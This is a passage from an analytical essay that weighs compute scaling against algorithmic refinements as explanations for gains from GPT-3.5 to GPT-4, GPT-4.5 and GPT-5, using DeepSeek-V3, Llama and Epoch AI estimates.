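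The corrected Chinchilla law, applied to active parameters, gives DeepSeek-V3 a reducible loss of 0.134, almost the same as PaLM's 0.133 and well above GPT-4's 0.084. A model with DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and tokens, trained with the recipe behind the law, should therefore have performed about as well as PaLM. DeepSeek-V3 scored 18 points higher on MMLU, which shows how much the recipe had changed. Applied to all 671 billion parameters, the law gives a loss of 0.069, so the experts alone might explain a large part of the improvement.

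In the 32 months between PaLM and DeepSeek-V3, refinements across the field and a modest increase in compute added about as many MMLU points at this budget as OpenAI added between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If refinements produced OpenAI's gain, the company would have had to make nearly three years of the field's progress in five to twelve months. Another developer may have reached this level before DeepSeek, which would shorten the comparison, and OpenAI may have been ahead of the field, but the gap between three years and one is large.

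A yearly rate gives a similar answer. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 with 4.6 to 6.4 times less compute, 21 months after GPT-4's release. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 a year, close to the 2.7 in the 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, refinements over the same five to twelve months would account for 15–33% of the gain on a log scale, if compute grew eightfold.

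### Refinements in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's published methods include some algorithmic refinements. Its model uses smaller and more numerous experts than older designs, and a few of them process every token. About 5.5% of its parameters are active for each token, compared with about 15% in the leaked design of GPT-4. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead and found that this improved its benchmark scores.

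Another refinement spreads tokens more evenly among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the network gives every expert a score and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. If a few experts receive most of the tokens, the rest learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the number slightly for overloaded experts and raised it slightly for underused ones. This avoids most of the conflict with the main task because the number affects only which experts process a token, not how much each contributes to the output.

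Altman may have meant this sort of change by a small win, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4 contained anything similar. Other parts of DeepSeek's work count as scale. DeepSeek used a less precise number format for much of the arithmetic and had chips exchange data while they were calculating. Those changes produced more operations per chip-hour and helped keep the rental value of the final run to $5.6 million, which excludes earlier research and test runs.

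### Smaller models without smaller runs

DeepSeek-V3 was part of a wider shift towards smaller models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters in total and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Both were among the best models available at the time, but were much smaller than GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion. If model sizes had kept growing at the earlier rate, leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then.

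Erdil inferred these sizes from speed and price. OpenAI ran GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens a second for each user and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate model, ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil estimated the cost of running networks of different sizes on Nvidia's H200 chips and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since OpenAI's profit margin is unknown.

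Open models, whose sizes are public, support the same conclusion. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, both beat the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of GPT-4's leaked active count and about one twenty-sixth of its leaked total.

These cases are strong evidence against the view that more parameters alone produced the gain. They are weaker evidence about compute, because a small model can still have a large training run. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the estimate for GPT-4. Its estimate for Mistral Large 2 is almost identical to GPT-4's, though it partly inferred that figure from the model's MMLU score. Llama 3.3 is better evidence for algorithmic refinement, because its known size and token count imply about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less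 than a third of the estimate for GPT-4.

Cheap models caught up more on some tests than on others. GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI called its fastest and cheapest model, scored 80.1% on MMLU, six points below the original GPT-4. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, it scored 50.3%, close to GPT-4o's 53.6%. Small models may lag more on MMLU because it covers 57 subjects and a small network has less room to store facts. Models trained to reason before answering can make up the difference. In *simple-evals*, OpenAI's published table of test results, o4-mini scored 90.3% on MMLU in its strongest setting. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either nano or o4-mini.

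### Other explanations for the later scores

Developers trained these models after GPT-4, which gave them advantages that OpenAI did not have in 2022. One is distillation, which Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably used to make GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a post quoted in *Compute-intensive models*. If a small model did learn from a larger one, its own training compute is less than the total needed to produce its abilities, because the developer had to train the larger model first.

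DeepSeek acknowledges distilling from one of its R1 reasoning models, but only in post-training. The post-trained version scored 88.5% on MMLU and the base model 87.1%, so this distillation accounts for little of the result. Some text written by ChatGPT and GPT-4 had presumably reached the web by the time DeepSeek collected its training data, but nobody has measured how much that helped.

Later models also trained on far more tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 processed 400 tokens per active parameter and Llama 3.3 processed 214, compared with an estimated 46 for GPT-4 and the Chinchilla optimum of about 20. Erdil attributes this largely to demand for AI products after ChatGPT, since a smaller network is cheaper to run for millions of users. That demand explains why the models are small but not why they needed so little training compute. For a dense network like Llama 3.3, the corrected Chinchilla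 law implies that training on this many tokens per parameter takes 1.7 times the compute of a compute-optimal run with the same loss. The rest of the training recipe must have saved enough compute to offset that increase.

Developers may also train on more textbooks and exam-style material to raise their scores on tests such as MMLU, whose questions have been online for years. In the podcast excerpts published by Lockwood, an OpenAI speaker said that human tests become "somewhat degenerate" for a model trained on the entire internet. OpenAI therefore preferred to measure loss on its own unpublished code. No comparable measurement covers both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.

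DeepSeek-V3 also did well on tests other than MMLU. Its post-trained version scored 59.1% on GPQA, more than the 53.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. MMLU-like training data therefore probably doesn't explain all of its performance, although distillation from a reasoning model may have helped on GPQA. Even if the choice of training data inflated the base model's MMLU score by five points, DeepSeek-V3 would still be 12 points above GPT-3.5, which used a similar amount of compute.

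### Models with more compute than GPT-4

Llama 3.1 405B is a favorable test of whether more compute alone could have brought the GPT-3.5 recipe to GPT-4's performance, because Meta used a 2024 recipe and 1.8 times GPT-4's estimated compute. Its base model still scored two points lower than GPT-4 on MMLU. Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 with about a fifth of the compute.

OpenAI's early 2022 recipe therefore probably would not have matched GPT-4's MMLU score with less compute than Meta used. But Llama 3.1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-3.5, which is most of the 16-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This result is evidence against the claim that more compute alone could produce the whole gain, but it is consistent with compute producing most of it. Different prompts could also account for the two-point difference between Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, and DeepSeek and OpenAI ran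 their tests separately.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a much larger step in compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30–50% utilisation, that is between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of about 3 × 10²⁶, or 14 times the estimate for GPT-4. This roughly matches Lockwood's excerpts from the podcast, in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company was "aiming for another 10x jump". Another speaker said that each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a number means about tenfold.

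OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a reasoning model, but published no comparison with the original GPT-4.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Missed points recovered | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 38% | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 30% | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 19% | 81.1 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1 | 74.4 | 17% | not given |
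| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 12% | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 11% | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test but gained only 11–38% of the points GPT-4o missed, whereas GPT-4 had gained 32–81% of the points GPT-3.5 missed on its seven benchmarks. The tests are different, though, and GPT-4o was harder to beat than GPT-4 because OpenAI had refined its methods in the meantime. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57–63% of queries, depending on the type of query. Testers had preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 in 70% of such comparisons.

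### Did GPT-4.5 fall short of the trend?

Many commentators thought so. Lockwood called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", and The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* considered disappointment justified because the model was expensive, slow and outdated. According to Fortune (2025), it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, disagreed. He told Axios (*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind*, 2025) that GPT-4.5 was about 20% better on some of his company's tasks and that he saw no diminishing returns yet, although he expected the next gains to come from reasoning.

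Much of this dispute is about value for money, which a scaling law doesn't predict. A model can follow the law exactly and still disappoint customers who can get most of the benefit from a cheaper one. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, ten times GPT-4's compute should lower the reducible loss by about a third, about the same as the estimated 30% fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's speakers said in the podcast that test loss remained predictable, but the company did not publish the loss.

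The regression by Mertens and colleagues seems to provide stronger evidence of a shortfall, since GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 log-odds below what its compute and other factors predicted. They assumed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, however. Even 100,000 H100 chips running at full peak speed for 165 days would perform only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in the usual number format. With 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the predicted log-odds fall by

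0.79 × log₁₀((4 × 10²⁷) ÷ (3 × 10²⁶)) ≈ 0.9,

which leaves a shortfall of about 0.4. Refitting the whole regression would change the number somewhat, but most of the apparent failure probably comes from the compute figure.

GPT-4.5 also does not isolate the effect of scale, because OpenAI credited "architecture and optimization innovations" as well as more compute and data. The first version of its system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, described GPT-4.5 as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x", as quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge. The same sentence called it "not a frontier model". Fortune reports that OpenAI deleted that remark within hours, and Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also reports that it is missing from the updated card.

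OpenAI did not explain the efficiency claim. The claim probably does not refer to the cost of running the model, because GPT-4.5 cost 2.5 times as much per token as the original GPT-4. If it refers to training, refinements improved efficiency tenfold in the roughly two years between the ends of the two training runs, or about threefold a year. Refinements and compute would then have contributed about equally to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. But the claim is weak evidence, because it might be a careless description of tenfold growth in compute.

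According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the podcast, OpenAI's team started preparing about a year before training began and used smaller runs to check whether the benefits of each change persisted as models grew. The team was surprised by how differently the changes scaled. Checking them in smaller runs is a sensible precaution if gains often shrink in large runs, as they did in the published optimiser tests. The team had less to gain from compute alone because GPT-4.5 was limited partly by data. Lockwood quotes a speaker who expected future progress to come from "stacking data efficiency wins: 10% here, 20% there".

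### GPT-5

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

The main reason was reasoning training, which developers began using around September 2024. It is post-training that teaches the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that it lets a company reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. A model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training might need only $20 million of pre-training, with the same spending on post-training. The estimate is rough and varies by benchmark. It fits the results for o3-mini,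 which was far ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics but behind it on questions in many languages.

Progress did not slow much as a result. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI notes that time horizon rose 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Training compute grew about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on the central estimates. It almost certainly grew much less from GPT-4 to GPT-5 if GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but did not clearly beat the best competitors.

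This is good evidence that refinements can replace scale, but weak evidence about how OpenAI made GPT-4. Reasoning training came two years after GPT-4's pre-training ended, and GPT-4's own post-training hardly changed its exam scores. A reasoning model also produces many more tokens for each answer, so part of the compute saved in training is needed later to run the model, and the definition of training compute excludes that part.

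Finding these refinements also took a lot of compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably needed more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It thinks GPT-5's final training run was smaller partly because OpenAI was short of compute for experiments and short of time, with competitors catching up. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once the company had learned to use reasoning training at that scale.
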